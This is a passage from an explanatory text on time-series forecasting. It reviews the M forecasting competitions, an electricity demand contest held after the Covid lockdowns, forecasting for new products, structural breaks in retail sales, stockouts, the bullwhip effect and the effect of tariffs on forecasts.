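| Monthly | 12.1 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.6 |

With more forecast origins, Box–Jenkins moved from slightly behind AEP to slightly ahead, so small differences in the original rankings mean little. Carbone and Andersen did not re-estimate the models as the origin moved, so their test also gives a rough indication of how quickly the coefficients became outdated. Box–Jenkins errors rose for quarterly series but fell for monthly ones, so there is no clear sign that its coefficients went out of date.

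Another commentator, Robert McLaughlin, compared the 15 methods with naive forecasts on 68 monthly series. The naive forecast had an average error of 20%, and the best method reduced this by 38%. But only six of the 15 beat a naive forecast that allowed for the season. Most of the methods' advantage over the simpler naive forecast came from seasonal patterns, which they had learned from several years of data and which evidently still held.

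### M3 and the Theta method

The M3 competition, published in 2000, used 3,003 series, mostly yearly, quarterly and monthly, and scored forecasts by symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE). Theta, a new method by Vassilis Assimakopoulos and Kostas Nikolopoulos, won.

Theta removes the seasonal pattern and fits a straight line to the whole history. It then creates a second series by doubling each observation's distance from that line, and forecasts this series with simple exponential smoothing. Finally, it averages this forecast with the extended line and adds the seasonal pattern back.

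Suppose the straight line through a shop's sales has reached 120 units and rises by 2 a week, but recent sales have been about 126. The second series is then at about 132. The forecast for next week is (122 + 132)/2 = 127, and the forecasts for the two weeks after that are 128 and 129. Theta takes the level mainly from recent sales and the trend from the whole history, but the forecast grows at only half the historical rate.

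The table shows the M3 scores. The second column comes from a later recalculation, which gave slightly different figures for most methods. ForecastPro and Autobox are commercial programs, and the last three rows show open-source software written after the competition.

| Method | sMAPE, published | sMAPE, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | 13.01 | 12.76 |
| ForecastPro, free choice of method | 13.19 | 13.06 |
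| ForecastPro, ARIMA only | 14.01 | 13.72 |
| Autobox, best of three entries | 14.41 | 13.82 |
| Autobox, worst of three entries | 15.33 | 15.46 |
| Later exponential smoothing | – | 13.07 |
| Later automatic ARIMA | – | 13.57 |
| Average of the two later methods | – | 12.77 |

In the M3 competition, automatic ARIMA lost to Theta by one percentage point. The automatic ARIMA entries differed from one another by 1.3 points on the same series. Instability alone can't explain that difference, so much must also depend on how a program chooses and fits its model. Later ARIMA software came closer to exponential smoothing in accuracy, and averaging the forecasts from the two matched Theta. But its developers could already see the M3 data, so this was an easier test than the original competitors faced.

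### M4: many series, but few difficult ones

The M4 competition, held in 2018, had 100,000 series, ranging from hourly to yearly. It ranked methods by combining sMAPE and MASE, each measured relative to a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Slawek Smyl's winning method combined exponential smoothing with a neural network trained on many series. Its sMAPE was 11.4%, compared with 12.3% for Theta and 12.7% for both automatic ARIMA and automatic exponential smoothing.

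ARIMA was therefore no longer at a disadvantage in M4. If unstable series had caused its earlier defeats, either the M4 series were more stable or the newer software handled instability better. The M3 results suggest that the software was at least part of the reason.

The M4 series may also have been unusually regular. *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) reports that the organisers excluded series with missing values and intermittent series, in which many periods have no sales. They also required more than three full seasonal cycles (over three years for a monthly series), except for weekly series, which needed only 80 observations. These rules left out recently launched products and those that often go weeks without a sale.

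Bojer and Meldgaard compared M4 with six contests on Kaggle, a website where companies post prediction problems. Five involved sales or customer visits, and the sixth involved visits to Wikipedia pages. In four contests, more than 98% of the series were at least partly intermittent. Most of the business series also had weaker trends than the typical M4 series and weaker correlation between neighbouring observations. The M4 scores are therefore a poor guide to how well ARIMA or exponential smoothing would forecast sales of an individual product in a shop.

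### M5: Walmart's sales

M5, held in 2020, tested forecasts for individual products. Competitors received more than five years of daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores, along with prices and a calendar of events, and forecast the next 28 days. Each product in each store had its own series, which made 30,490, and sums by store, department, state and other groupings brought the total to 42,840.

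The error measure was a variant of the MASE that uses squared errors:

RMSSE = √(MSFE / mean squared error of one-step naive forecasts on the past data)

So many daily sales were zero that absolute errors would have rewarded forecasts close to zero. The organisers therefore used squared errors, which reward forecasts close to average sales. They weighted each series by its recent sales in dollars to calculate the overall score, the WRMSSE.

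Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, compared the entries with 24 standard methods. The best of these chose an exponential smoothing model for each product in each store and added up the forecasts. It beat all the organisers' ARIMA versions and 92.5% of the 5,507 teams. But the winner, a student named YeonJun Im, averaged six LightGBM tree models for each series and had an error 22.4% lower than that of exponential smoothing.

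| Method | Total sales | Store and department | Product and store | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.967 | 1.764 | 1.253 | 1.752 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.560 | 0.888 | 1.176 | 0.847 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 0.921 | 0.994 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| Best exponential smoothing | 0.426 | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.671 |
| Winner | 0.199 | 0.573 | 0.884 | 0.520 |

The 92.5% figure overstates the strength of exponential smoothing. More than half of the teams did worse than the naive forecast, so many entries were probably casual attempts. The winner's error was 53% lower than that of exponential smoothing for total sales, but only 3% lower for individual products in individual stores. When Makridakis and colleagues ranked the top 50 teams with every series counting equally, the winner came 13th and the runner-up 47th.

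The winning models in M5 also trained on years of sales, so the competition doesn't show that old data had stopped being useful. They had the advantage of learning from many products at once and using prices and events. The organisers' own tests give some idea of how much outside information helped. An ARIMA model that forecast total sales and then divided the forecast among the products had 13% less error when it included events and the days when customers could use food benefits. Exponential smoothing had 6% less error with the same information.

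Two of the five prizewinners also adjusted the level of their forecasts. The fifth-placed entry rescaled its forecasts so that average sales in each department of each store matched those of the previous 28 days, much like the robust devices that economists use after a level shift. The runner-up adjusted tree-based forecasts to match the trend in a neural network's forecasts of broader totals. Both adjustments guarded against models that had kept an outdated level, though neither is evidence that a shift had occurred.

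M5 was also a mild test of how well models handle change. The organisers picked the test period at random from Walmart's data, requiring only that it have enough history before it and include at least two special events. All the scores come from the same four weeks in May and June 2016.

### M6: ranking shares and funds

The M6 competition ran live from 2022 to 2023. Every four weeks for a year, competitors forecast how 50 American shares and 50 exchange-traded funds would rank by return over the next four weeks, giving each one a probability of finishing in each fifth of the ranking. They also submitted investment decisions, which the organisers scored separately.

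The ranked probability score compares the cumulative probabilities with the outcome, so a forecast that misses by one fifth gets a lower (better) score than one that misses by four. The organisers' benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 20%, which scores 0.16 on average. The best entries improved on it only slightly.

Repeated live forecasts test adaptation better than a single hidden period does. But M6 had no ARIMA or exponential smoothing benchmark, and the relative returns of shares are hard to predict even when the process doesn't change. M6's results are therefore weak evidence about why fitting a sales forecast to a long history might make it less accurate.

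### Were unstable series the reason?

Each M competition had a different winner, and the organisers can't easily say why. In *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022) asked forecasting experts for an explanation. Of the 17 who replied, more cited the choice of dataset than any other explanation. This is only a small group's opinion, and it doesn't identify which features of the data mattered. Alroomi and colleagues recommend that competitors explain in advance why they expect their methods to work.

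Simple methods can also beat ARIMA on stable series, partly because of estimation error. Each coefficient estimated on such a series adds roughly 1/n of the shock variance to the one-step MSFE, where n is the number of observations. With 50 observations, the MSFE is about 10% above the minimum for a model with five coefficients and about 4% above it for a model with two, so the larger model's typical error is about 3% higher. In M3, the sMAPE of automatic ARIMA was 8% higher than Theta's, so estimation error could account for part of the gap but probably not all of it.

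Overfitting and poor model selection can add to the difference. A program that tries dozens of ARIMA models may choose one that happens to match the noise in the history. In Rob Hyndman's simulation, described earlier, the chosen ARIMA models did worse than simple exponential smoothing even though every series came from a stable process within the ARIMA family.

The M5 teams had a similar problem when choosing among their own forecasts. Although 672 teams submitted at least one forecast that would have beaten exponential smoothing, only 415 chose one as their final entry. Makridakis and colleagues think misleading validation scores were the likely cause.

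The success of exponential smoothing suggests that the levels of many series move, but a level can move without a change in the process. In an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, which gives the same forecasts, the level moves every period while the coefficients stay constant, so a long history helps in estimating how much weight to give the latest observation. If exponential smoothing beat an AR model with a fixed mean, that would be evidence against the fixed mean, but it wouldn't show that the old data came from a different process.

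The M-Competition provides a rough test of how instability affects forecasts. In Makridakis's summary of the results, series that ended before 1973 did not have smaller errors than series that ended after 1974, although many economic forecasters believed that their work had become harder after the oil shock of 1973–74. The two groups contained different series, so the comparison doesn't prove that the shock was harmless, but it doesn't support the idea that instability explains the results.

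The results for adaptive smoothing also suggest that lasting shifts were uncommon. An adaptive method raises its smoothing weight after repeated errors in one direction, so it should have done well if such shifts had been common. Everette Gardner compared such a method with fixed-weight smoothing in Armstrong and Lusk's collection. Fixed weights were more accurate in all 14 comparisons of one-step forecasts on the sample of 111 series. However, the adaptive method also overreacts to noise, so it could have been less accurate even if some of the series had shifted.

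Robert Fildes, who ran one of the competing methods, concluded that trends typically don't persist and that unstable parameters explained why different methods did best at different horizons. FORSYS, which flattens its trends, was the best method at long horizons. But a stable AR process with a high φ also produces long rises and falls that look like trends and then fade, so flattening a trend can help even when the process hasn't changed.

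Sprangers and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing short and long histories of the same M4 series, in the experiment described in the previous section. Using the full history instead of a short one lowered the error of automatic exponential smoothing by 21% for weekly series, 17% for monthly, 7% for quarterly and 2% for daily. The result may not apply to methods that weight all observations equally, and part of the gain probably came from better estimates of the seasonal pattern.

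In the study by Eklund and colleagues described earlier, averaging forecasts over many estimation windows clearly improved accuracy for the British series, where tests found many breaks, but helped less consistently for the American ones, where tests found few. One would expect this pattern if breaks make old data less useful, although the two sets of series also differed in other ways.

The M competitions are weak evidence that models fitted to long histories lose accuracy because processes change. They are much better evidence that automatically chosen ARIMA models with many coefficients can be a poor default, whether or not the process has changed. To separate the two explanations, a competition needs data with a break at a known date.

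### A contest after a known break

The Covid-19 lockdowns caused such a break. *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest, hosted by the data platform IEEE DataPort, to forecast hourly electricity demand in an undisclosed city. Competitors had data from March 2017 onward, including the sharp fall in demand in spring 2020. They forecast demand for each of 30 days in January and February 2021, 16 to 40 hours ahead, and received new data after each forecast.

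The score was the mean absolute error over all 30 days. The final table in Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* includes a benchmark that repeated demand from the latest complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday).

| Place | Competitor | Mean absolute error (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joseph de Vilmarest and Yannig Goude | 10,844 |
| 2 | Hongqiao Peng | 11,849 |
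| 3 | Florian Ziel | 11,890 |
| – | Benchmark | 15,515 |

Average demand was about 1.1 million kW, so the winners' typical error was about 1% of demand and the benchmark's about 1.4%. Twenty teams finished, but only nine were clearly better than the benchmark. Farrokhabadi and colleagues found the winners significantly more accurate than everyone else, but found no significant difference between second place and fifth.

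### What the winners adapted

De Vilmarest and Goude, who had also worked on the study of French demand during lockdown, fitted several models to data from before 2020 and then used a Kalman filter to update only some of the coefficients (*State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, 2021). As in the French study, they rescaled the curves of the generalized additive model (GAM) without changing their shape, and in the neural network they updated only the last layer. The models could therefore keep what they had learned about temperature and the calendar from the long history while the updated coefficients followed the new conditions.

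The table compares versions of the same models over the competition period. The errors are in megawatts. "AR" is an autoregressive model that uses only past demand.

| Version | AR | Linear regression | GAM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Constant coefficients, estimates refined daily | 20.5 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| The same, with a break in March 2020 | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
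| Drifting coefficients, speed based on data before 2020 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| The same, with a break in March 2020 | 16.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| Drifting coefficients, speed based on 2020 data | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Drifting coefficients, speed updated continuously | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

The best updating method halved the linear regression's error and reduced the GAM's by 45% and the neural network's by 26%. Without updating, the regression and the GAM did much worse than a benchmark that repeated the values from a recent day. This is strong evidence that the relationships they had learned before 2020 no longer held, and that the models were still useful once their coefficients could change.

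Updating barely improved the AR model. In January and February 2020, before the break, it had been the least accurate of the four, with an error of 27.0 megawatts, compared with 19.3 to 20.6 for the others. A year later, it was the most accurate of the non-updated models. De Vilmarest and Goude's equation for it has no constant, so its forecasts were not pulled back toward an old mean. The other three models included a straight-line trend over time, which may also have made their forecasts less accurate after demand fell.

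An autoregressive model can still forecast well after a level shift if it relies on recent observations rather than a fixed mean. But it couldn't use weather data, and the other models became more accurate than the autoregressive model once they could adapt.

Every figure in the last table also includes a correction based on each model's latest errors. Before the break, this correction lowered the neural network's error by only 3%. During the competition, it lowered the error of the network that was never updated by 57%. Leaving the models alone therefore harmed accuracy more than the table shows. The result also supports the view that such corrections act as insurance against breaks, although here they did not reduce accuracy before the break.

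Adding a break in March 2020 to the constant-coefficient versions helped the linear regression but made the other three models much worse, so knowing the date of the break wasn't enough. One likely reason is that demand kept changing after the lockdown, so estimates based on all the data since March mixed several different situations. Letting the coefficients drift worked better, provided they could drift fast enough. The linear regression's error was 14.9 when the drift speed was based on calm data and 11.2 when it was based on 2020.

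De Vilmarest and Goude also tested a method called VIKING, which keeps re-estimating how fast the coefficients are changing. It came close to the best results without needing that rate to be set in advance. But they improved the method after the competition, so its results reflect some hindsight.

### Keeping both short and long histories

Ziel came third with a different approach, described in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021). He fitted models to eight windows of past data, ranging from 28 to 1,123 days, and combined their forecasts with weights that changed according to recent accuracy. The models fitted to short windows could adapt to new behaviour, while those fitted to long windows had enough data to learn annual patterns.

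For the forecast of 1 February 2021, Ziel's procedure selected five models. Two used about three years of data, one used about three months and another about seven months. On the validation data, the combination's error was about 10% lower than that of the best single model. The procedure could have selected only models with short windows but included some with long ones, so the data from before the break was evidently still useful.

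Combining forecasts helped de Vilmarest and Goude too, but less. Their best single model had an error of 11.2 megawatts, compared with 10.9 for a weighted combination of all 28 versions. Three of the top four teams combined several models. All the teams that Farrokhabadi and colleagues reviewed retrained or updated their models with data from recent days.

The competition covered only one city for one month, starting about ten months after the break, so competitors had a lot of data from the new conditions. The results show how to forecast during a partial recovery, but not which method would have done best in the first week of lockdown, when almost no such data existed.

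The winners might have done better if they had changed their method less. During the competition, they kept adjusting their combination of models by hand, often because of results from the previous few weeks. On 8 February, for example, they relied on a single model because it had performed best over the past week. De Vilmarest and Goude later calculated that keeping the original procedure throughout would have lowered their error from 10.84 to 10.51 megawatts.

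## What happens when products, suppliers and customers change

Forecasters in the electricity contest had three years of data from before the break and ten months from after it. A shop that launched a product three weeks ago has only three weekly observations of it. No choice of estimation window or smoothing weight can make up for so little data, so the shop's forecaster has to find a history from another source.

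### Splicing an old product's history onto a new one

Many new products replace similar older ones. *Know your time series* calls these replacements semi-new products and recommends starting their forecasts from the old product's history. One way is to splice the two series by rescaling the old sales to the new product's level and treating the result as a single history.

Suppose a shop replaces a shampoo with a reformulated version. The old shampoo sold 100 units a week on average over the year, but only 80 a week in March. The new one sells 96 a week in its first four weeks, all in March, so its yearly average should be about 96/0.8 = 120. The shop multiplies the old shampoo's sales history by 1.2 and fits its usual model to the scaled data. If the old shampoo sold 150 units a week in December, the new one should sell about 180.

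The shop has to estimate only one new number, the ratio between the two levels, and four weeks are enough for a rough estimate. If weekly sales vary around their usual level with a standard deviation of 10 units, the estimated yearly average has a standard error of about 6.

Launch weeks are often unusual, though. A launch promotion makes the ratio too high, and leftover stock of the old version makes it too low. Splicing also assumes that people buy the new version at the same times of year as the old one. For a new variant, such as another scent, the forecaster can take the trend and seasonal pattern from the whole category instead.

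### Forecasting by analogy

A product with no predecessor may still resemble earlier launches. Suppose five comparable products made between 7% and 14% of their first-year sales in their first four weeks, and 10% on average. If a new product sells 400 units in its first four weeks, the forecast for its first year is about 4,000 units. Using the highest and lowest of the five percentages instead gives forecasts of about 2,900 and 5,700, a rough range for the uncertainty.

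The choice of comparable products can bias the forecast. If the shop withdrew its failed launches after two months, those products have no first-year total, and a forecast based on the remaining five will be too high.

The review *Retail forecasting* (Fildes, Ma and Kolassa, 2019) found only limited evidence on how well methods for new products work. Its update, *Post-script* (Fildes, Kolassa and Ma, 2022), is more encouraging about machine learning. One study it cites groups past fashion products by their sales patterns, predicts which group a new product belongs to, and forecasts from that group. Another uses customers' clicks on a flash-sale website, which let the retailer judge a new product within hours.

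### Why early sales can exaggerate later ones

Early sales of a new product can mislead forecasters because many early buyers are only trying it. In *A Dynamic Changepoint Model for New Product Sales Forecasting*, Fader, Hardie and Huang (2004) studied a fruit drink they call Kiwi Bubbles, using a market research firm's records of purchases by 2,799 people during the drink's year-long test. They fitted a standard model, in which each customer's buying rate stays constant, to the first 26 weeks. The model matched sales well over those weeks but overestimated the first-year total by 23%.

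In their own model, a customer's buying rate can change after each purchase. If the customer has made j repeat purchases so far, the probability of a change is:

1 − A(1 − e^(−B(j + 1)))

The constants A and B, estimated from the data, were 0.966 and 1.367 for Kiwi Bubbles. They give a 28% chance of a change after the first purchase and a 10% chance after the second. The chance eventually settles at about 3.5%, so most experienced customers have a stable habit.

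When a customer's buying rate changes, the model draws the new rate at random from the distribution for the whole population. Most of that population hardly ever buys the product, while early buyers tend to buy heavily. The new rate is therefore usually lower than the old one, and sales per customer slow as the product ages.

The table shows the error in first-year sales forecasts from simpler versions of the model, which assume that customers buy at random times.

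| Assumption about buying rates | Without promotion data | With promotion data |
|---|---|---|
| They never change | 30.7% too high | 12.7% too high |
| A change is equally likely after every purchase | 4.0% too low | 4.9% too high |
| A change becomes less likely with experience | 6.8% too low | 4.7% too high |

Allowing rates to change made the biggest difference. Making those changes less likely with experience barely affected the total, but it greatly improved forecasts of how many customers would buy a second time. With promotion data, the average error of those forecasts fell from 21.7% to 4.1%.

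The model still needed 26 weeks of data to forecast sales accurately. It overestimated first-year sales by 37.5% when fitted to 12 weeks and by 27% when fitted to 20 weeks. Its forecasts of first purchases were accurate in every case. The errors came from its forecasts of repeat purchases, because few customers had yet bought the drink several times. Fader and colleagues don't claim that 26 weeks is the right length for other products.

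The other test product, a snack, was harder to forecast because the first 26 weeks contained only 77 repeat purchases, compared with 295 for the drink. The forecast of its first-year sales was 5.5% too low, even after errors in the forecast's components partly cancelled out. The forecasts for both products used the actual promotions from the second half of the year, which a company would know in advance only if it kept to its plans.

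The method requires records of individual customers. A shop that has only weekly totals can't tell whether 100 sales came from 100 people trying the product once or from 50 regular customers buying two each.

### Do changing customers spoil forecasts for established products?

Established products have long sales histories, but their customers may no longer respond to prices as they used to. For example, when a supermarket introduces its own brand, sales of premium national brands can become less sensitive to price and those of second-tier brands more sensitive. *Forecasting retailer product sales in the presence of structural change* (Huang, Fildes and Soopramanien, 2019) tests whether allowing for such changes makes forecasts more accurate.

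They used weekly sales of 1,831 SKUs (stock keeping units, or individual product lines) in 28 grocery categories, each from a different American store. They compared three basic methods:

- A benchmark that some retailers use, which applies exponential smoothing to sales in ordinary weeks. For a promotion week, it adds the extra sales from the most recent promotion.
- A regression on the product's own past sales, prices and promotions, with terms for the season and holidays.
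- The same regression with the prices and promotions of competing products added.

Huang and colleagues fitted each regression to 160 weeks of data and forecast the next eight weeks. They then moved both periods forward two weeks and repeated the process, for 18 forecast origins in total. They also tried adjusting for structural breaks in two ways, by averaging the forecasts from ten estimation windows and by applying an intercept correction based on the last 16 errors.

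The table shows each method's typical absolute error for forecasts one to eight weeks ahead, relative to the error of the regression on the product's own data.

| Method | All weeks | Promotion weeks | Other weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing plus promotion lift | 1.151 | 1.381 | 1.012 |
| Regression, own data | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The same, averaged over windows | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
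| The same, with intercept correction | 0.999 | 1.022 | 0.998 |
| Regression, competitors' data added | 0.993 | 0.981 | 0.998 |
| The same, averaged over windows | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
| The same, with intercept correction | 0.994 | 1.009 | 0.996 |

Averaging over windows reduced the error by about 0.5%, whereas replacing the benchmark with a regression reduced it by 13%. Almost all of the larger gain came from promotion weeks, when the regression's error was 28% lower than the benchmark's, compared with 1% lower in other weeks.

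The benchmark included the timing of promotions, but it forecast the same effect for each promotion as for the last one, whatever the discount. A retailer with a similar system would probably gain much more from recording its prices and promotions properly than from choosing a better estimation window. The comparison assumes that the retailer knows its prices eight weeks ahead, which is reasonable if it plans them.

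But the study is a weak test of shorter histories, because all ten windows were between 142 and 160 weeks long. If average sales had shifted 20 weeks before the forecast origin, 87.5% of the data in a 160-week average would predate the shift. Averaging over all ten windows would lower that share only to 86.7%, which would remove less than 1% of the bias. The small benefit therefore doesn't show that the old data were harmless, or that a 26-week window would have done badly.

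The intercept correction reacts faster and helped at short horizons, reducing the error of both regressions by about 1% one week ahead. Huang and colleagues then tested it on 1,605 SKUs from 28 other stores, where it lowered the error in weeks without promotions by 2.2%. It did not help in promotion weeks, probably because the latest errors mostly reflected the large random swings that promotions cause.

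The correction's effect also varied widely between categories. It reduced the error by 5% for milk and raised it by 5% for hot dogs.

Huang and colleagues intended to adjust only the series that had a break, but their test found a break more than 99% of the time. It checked up to 152 possible break dates in each series, using a strict significance threshold of 0.001 for each date. If the test's assumptions held, it would find false breaks in at most 15% of stable series. Either nearly every series had changed, or the large swings in promotion weeks violated those assumptions.

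Each SKU in the sample had to sell in at least 90% of the 202 weeks, so the sample favoured stable products and left out recent launches and products that the stores had dropped.

### When deliveries are late

A shop records what customers bought, which is less than they wanted if the shelf was empty. Suppose demand for a product averages 100 units a week with a standard deviation of 10, and the shop stocks exactly 100 each week. In weeks of high demand it sells out, so recorded sales average only 96. If the shop uses this average as its forecast and stocks 96, average recorded sales fall to 93.7 because the shop stocked less, even though customers want as much as before.

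A late delivery causes larger errors. If it leaves nothing to sell for two weeks, exponential smoothing with an α of 0.2 lowers the forecast from 100 to 64. Meanwhile some customers buy a substitute, so the substitute's forecast becomes too high.

Stockouts also distort comparisons between methods. If the test period includes weeks without stock, a forecast of zero will look very accurate. *Know your time series* warns that choosing models from such tests could drive a retailer out of business.

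The remedy is to record when the product was out of stock and exclude those weeks from both fitting and testing. Regression models can skip them, but ARIMA and exponential smoothing usually need replacement values, which the forecaster has to estimate from the weeks with reliable data.

A slower supplier also increases the shortage that an outdated model causes. The AR(1) model from earlier still had a mean of 100 after the shop's sales rose to 130. If each order has to cover one week, the shop orders 15 units too few. If a new supplier requires orders that cover four weeks, the shop orders 92 units too few. The shortage grows because the shop now depends on forecasts further ahead, even though neither the model nor customer demand has changed.

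### What a short window costs the supplier

Using a short window helps a shop follow a new level of demand but also makes its orders more erratic. Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that parents bought Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate while retailers' orders fluctuated widely. They called this the bullwhip effect.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues calculate in *The Bullwhip Effect* how much of this effect forecasting can cause. They consider a retailer that forecasts demand with a simple moving average of the last n weeks and waits L weeks for deliveries. Each week, the retailer orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to L times the forecast.

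Suppose L is 4, n is 5, and demand is 10 units higher than usual this week. The retailer replaces those 10 units. Its forecast also rises by 10/5 = 2 units a week, so it wants another 4 × 2 = 8 units in stock and orders 18 more than usual. Five weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average and the retailer orders 8 fewer than usual.

In general, the order equals:

(1 + L/n) × latest demand − (L/n) × demand n weeks earlier

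If demand is uncorrelated from week to week, the variance of this expression is (1 + L/n)² + (L/n)² times the variance of demand. Multiplying out gives:

order variance / demand variance = 1 + 2L/n + 2L²/n²

With L = 4 and n = 20, the ratio is 1 + 0.4 + 0.08 = 1.48. With n = 5, it is 1 + 1.6 + 1.28 = 3.88. These are lower bounds, because a retailer that also recalculates its safety stock every week will vary its orders even more.

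Exponential smoothing has the same effect, with a ratio of at least 1 + 2Lα + 2L²α²/(2 − α). The table compares the methods for three delivery times.

| Forecasting method | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-week average | 1.11 | 1.48 | 2.12 |
| 5-week average | 1.48 | 3.88 | 9.32 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.10 | 1.21 | 1.97 | 3.27 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.39 | 1.97 | 7.14 | 19.3 |

Adapting quickly to changes in demand adds the most variability to a retailer's orders when its supplier is slow to deliver. A retailer that kept the same target stock every week would reorder exactly what it had sold, so its orders would vary only as much as its sales, but it would not adapt to changes in demand.

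The supplier may also mistake the retailer's new method for a change in demand. If deliveries take four weeks and the retailer switches from a 20-week to a five-week average, the variance of its orders rises by a factor of about 2.6, although its customers are buying as before. Shortages distort orders further. Retailers who expect a supplier to ration its goods may order more than they need, because a larger order usually brings a larger share.

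The formula assumes a fixed delivery time and lets the retailer return excess stock for free, although Chen and colleagues report that simulations without free returns gave similar results. In practice the effect is usually milder. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* examined 4,689 American public companies from 1974 to 2008. About two-thirds of them bought from suppliers more variably than they sold to customers, and the median increase was 6.7% of total demand variability. The study measured quarterly variation across whole companies, so many weekly swings in individual products would have cancelled out.

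### Which pandemic sales to learn from

Covid-19 changed demand, supply and shopping habits at once. In their *Post-script*, Fildes and colleagues divide the resulting sales records into three kinds that need different treatment.

| Kind of record | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sales that are no guide to future demand | Zero sales while a store was closed, or panic buying just before shelves emptied | Mark as invalid |
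| Real demand that is unlikely to return | An unusually strong response to a promotion on olive oil | Model separately from normal periods |
| The start of a lasting pattern | Higher sales of face masks and hand sanitiser | Add an indicator that stays on in future periods |

A forecaster can also let the effect of promotions differ between phases of the pandemic, or use the number of Covid cases as a predictor. Either change adds coefficients that the forecaster must estimate from only a few months of data.

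Telling temporary changes from lasting ones was the hardest part. In September 2021, Fildes and colleagues still didn't know how many office workers would go back to commuting and to shopping near stations and offices, and no one could tell from sales data up to then.

They also found no published research on how the pandemic affected forecasting at individual retailers. They suspect that forecasters were too busy to work with academics, and that conditions changed faster than journals could publish. There is therefore much less evidence on what worked in retail than in electricity, where Obst and colleagues could compare many methods on data from the same lockdown.

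### Instacart's ten-day window

The grocery delivery company Instacart uses a model to predict whether an item will be on the shelf, not how much customers will buy. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that, starting in mid-March 2020, the model's accuracy measure fell from 93% to 61% as shoppers stockpiled goods such as toilet paper. Instacart cut the model's training data from several weeks to ten days at most, and by June the measure had recovered to about 85%.

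This is an example of old data losing their value, but it doesn't show how much the shorter window helped, because Instacart also adjusted the model's settings and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. Shelves may also have become more predictable once the first wave of panic buying had passed.

Instacart could use such a short window because it had so much data. Its couriers marked each item on an order as found or not found, and the model covered hundreds of millions of items. Ten days of these records contain far more information than ten days of sales at a single shop, which amount to one or two weekly observations.

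Instacart later found a way to react before its model had enough new data. *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* explains that the company offers an item only if the predicted probability of finding it exceeds a threshold. When conditions change abruptly, staff can adjust the threshold for a particular retailer, location or category. Raising it from 70% to 85%, for example, would give customers fewer items to choose from but increase the share of orders that are complete. Like an intercept correction, this changes how the company uses the model's output without refitting the model.

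### The tariff changes of 2025 and 2026

American import tariffs repeatedly changed prices and deliveries in 2025 and 2026. The New York Fed estimated that they had raised consumer goods prices by 2.9 percentage points (Tyson, 2026, *Tariffs pushed up consumer goods prices by 2.9 percentage points*). Large retailers later reversed some of the increases by using tariff refunds to cut prices, including $2.7 billion at Walmart (EMARKETER, 2026, *Why returns could get even worse this holiday*).

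These reports describe changes that would mislead a model fitted to past sales, though they measure prices rather than forecast errors. Howland (2026), in *Retailers did well in Q1. Was it just a mirage?*, points out that tariffs didn't affect prices until later in 2025. Dollar sales in early 2026 therefore looked strong compared with the same months of 2025, when prices were lower. If a retailer's model had projected this growth into the autumn, its forecast would have been too high, because by then the comparison months already included the higher prices. Forecasting units and prices separately avoids this mistake.

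Companies also bought goods earlier. In July, James reported that imports were surging as businesses tried to avoid new tariffs (*Retailers stock up ahead of expected tariff changes*, 2026). By August, a retail trade group projected that imports had already peaked (James, *Retailers stocked up for upcoming holiday season*, 2026).

Adapting quickly can do harm when shipments are only brought forward. Suppose an importer that normally receives 100 containers a month moves 30 from August to July, so it receives 130 in July, 70 in August and 100 in September.

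| Forecast | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run mean of 100 | 30 too low | 30 too high | Correct |
| Naive forecast | 30 too low | 60 too high | 30 too low |

The old mean is the more accurate forecast here because total demand over the three months hasn't changed. A forecaster who knows the date of the tariff can do better than either method by expecting a fall after the surge.

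Retailers have responded by shortening their buying cycles and looking for new suppliers, according to *On Election Day, retail experts say economic uncertainty is already reshaping prices* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026). If these changes let a retailer order four weeks ahead instead of eight, it doesn't have to forecast as far ahead, and its orders vary less. With forecasts based on a five-week moving average, the bullwhip ratio (the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand) falls from 9.32 to 3.88.

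The study of stock-market risk described earlier did evaluate forecasts during the 2025 tariff episode, but share prices respond to tariff news far faster than a shop's sales do.

### Demand sensing

Software vendors use the term "demand sensing" for short-term forecasting from current information, such as checkout data, weather, web traffic and stock levels in the supply chain. The aim is to detect changes before they appear in weekly or monthly sales figures.

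An order that a customer has already placed is direct evidence of future sales. Internet searches are a less dependable signal. Fildes and colleagues cite a critical review of the value of search data in forecasting demand, which later research had not convincingly answered.

The link between a signal and sales can change too. A model that forecasts sales from visits to a product's web page, instead of from past sales, still assumes that visitors will buy at the same rate as before. Suppose that rate is one in 20. If a viral video about the product brings 10,000 curious visitors, the model will forecast 500 sales, even if few of the visitors intend to buy.

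Early information is also useful only if the company can act on it. Learning about a jump in demand three days sooner helps a shop that receives deliveries every morning. It does little for next week's stock if the goods take eight weeks to arrive from abroad, although the company may move stock between stores or change its prices.

Manufacturers may gain more than retailers, because many of them see only retailers' orders. If a retailer shares its checkout data, the manufacturer can forecast from what customers buy, without the swings that the retailer's forecasting adds to its orders.

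### Adjusting forecasts by hand

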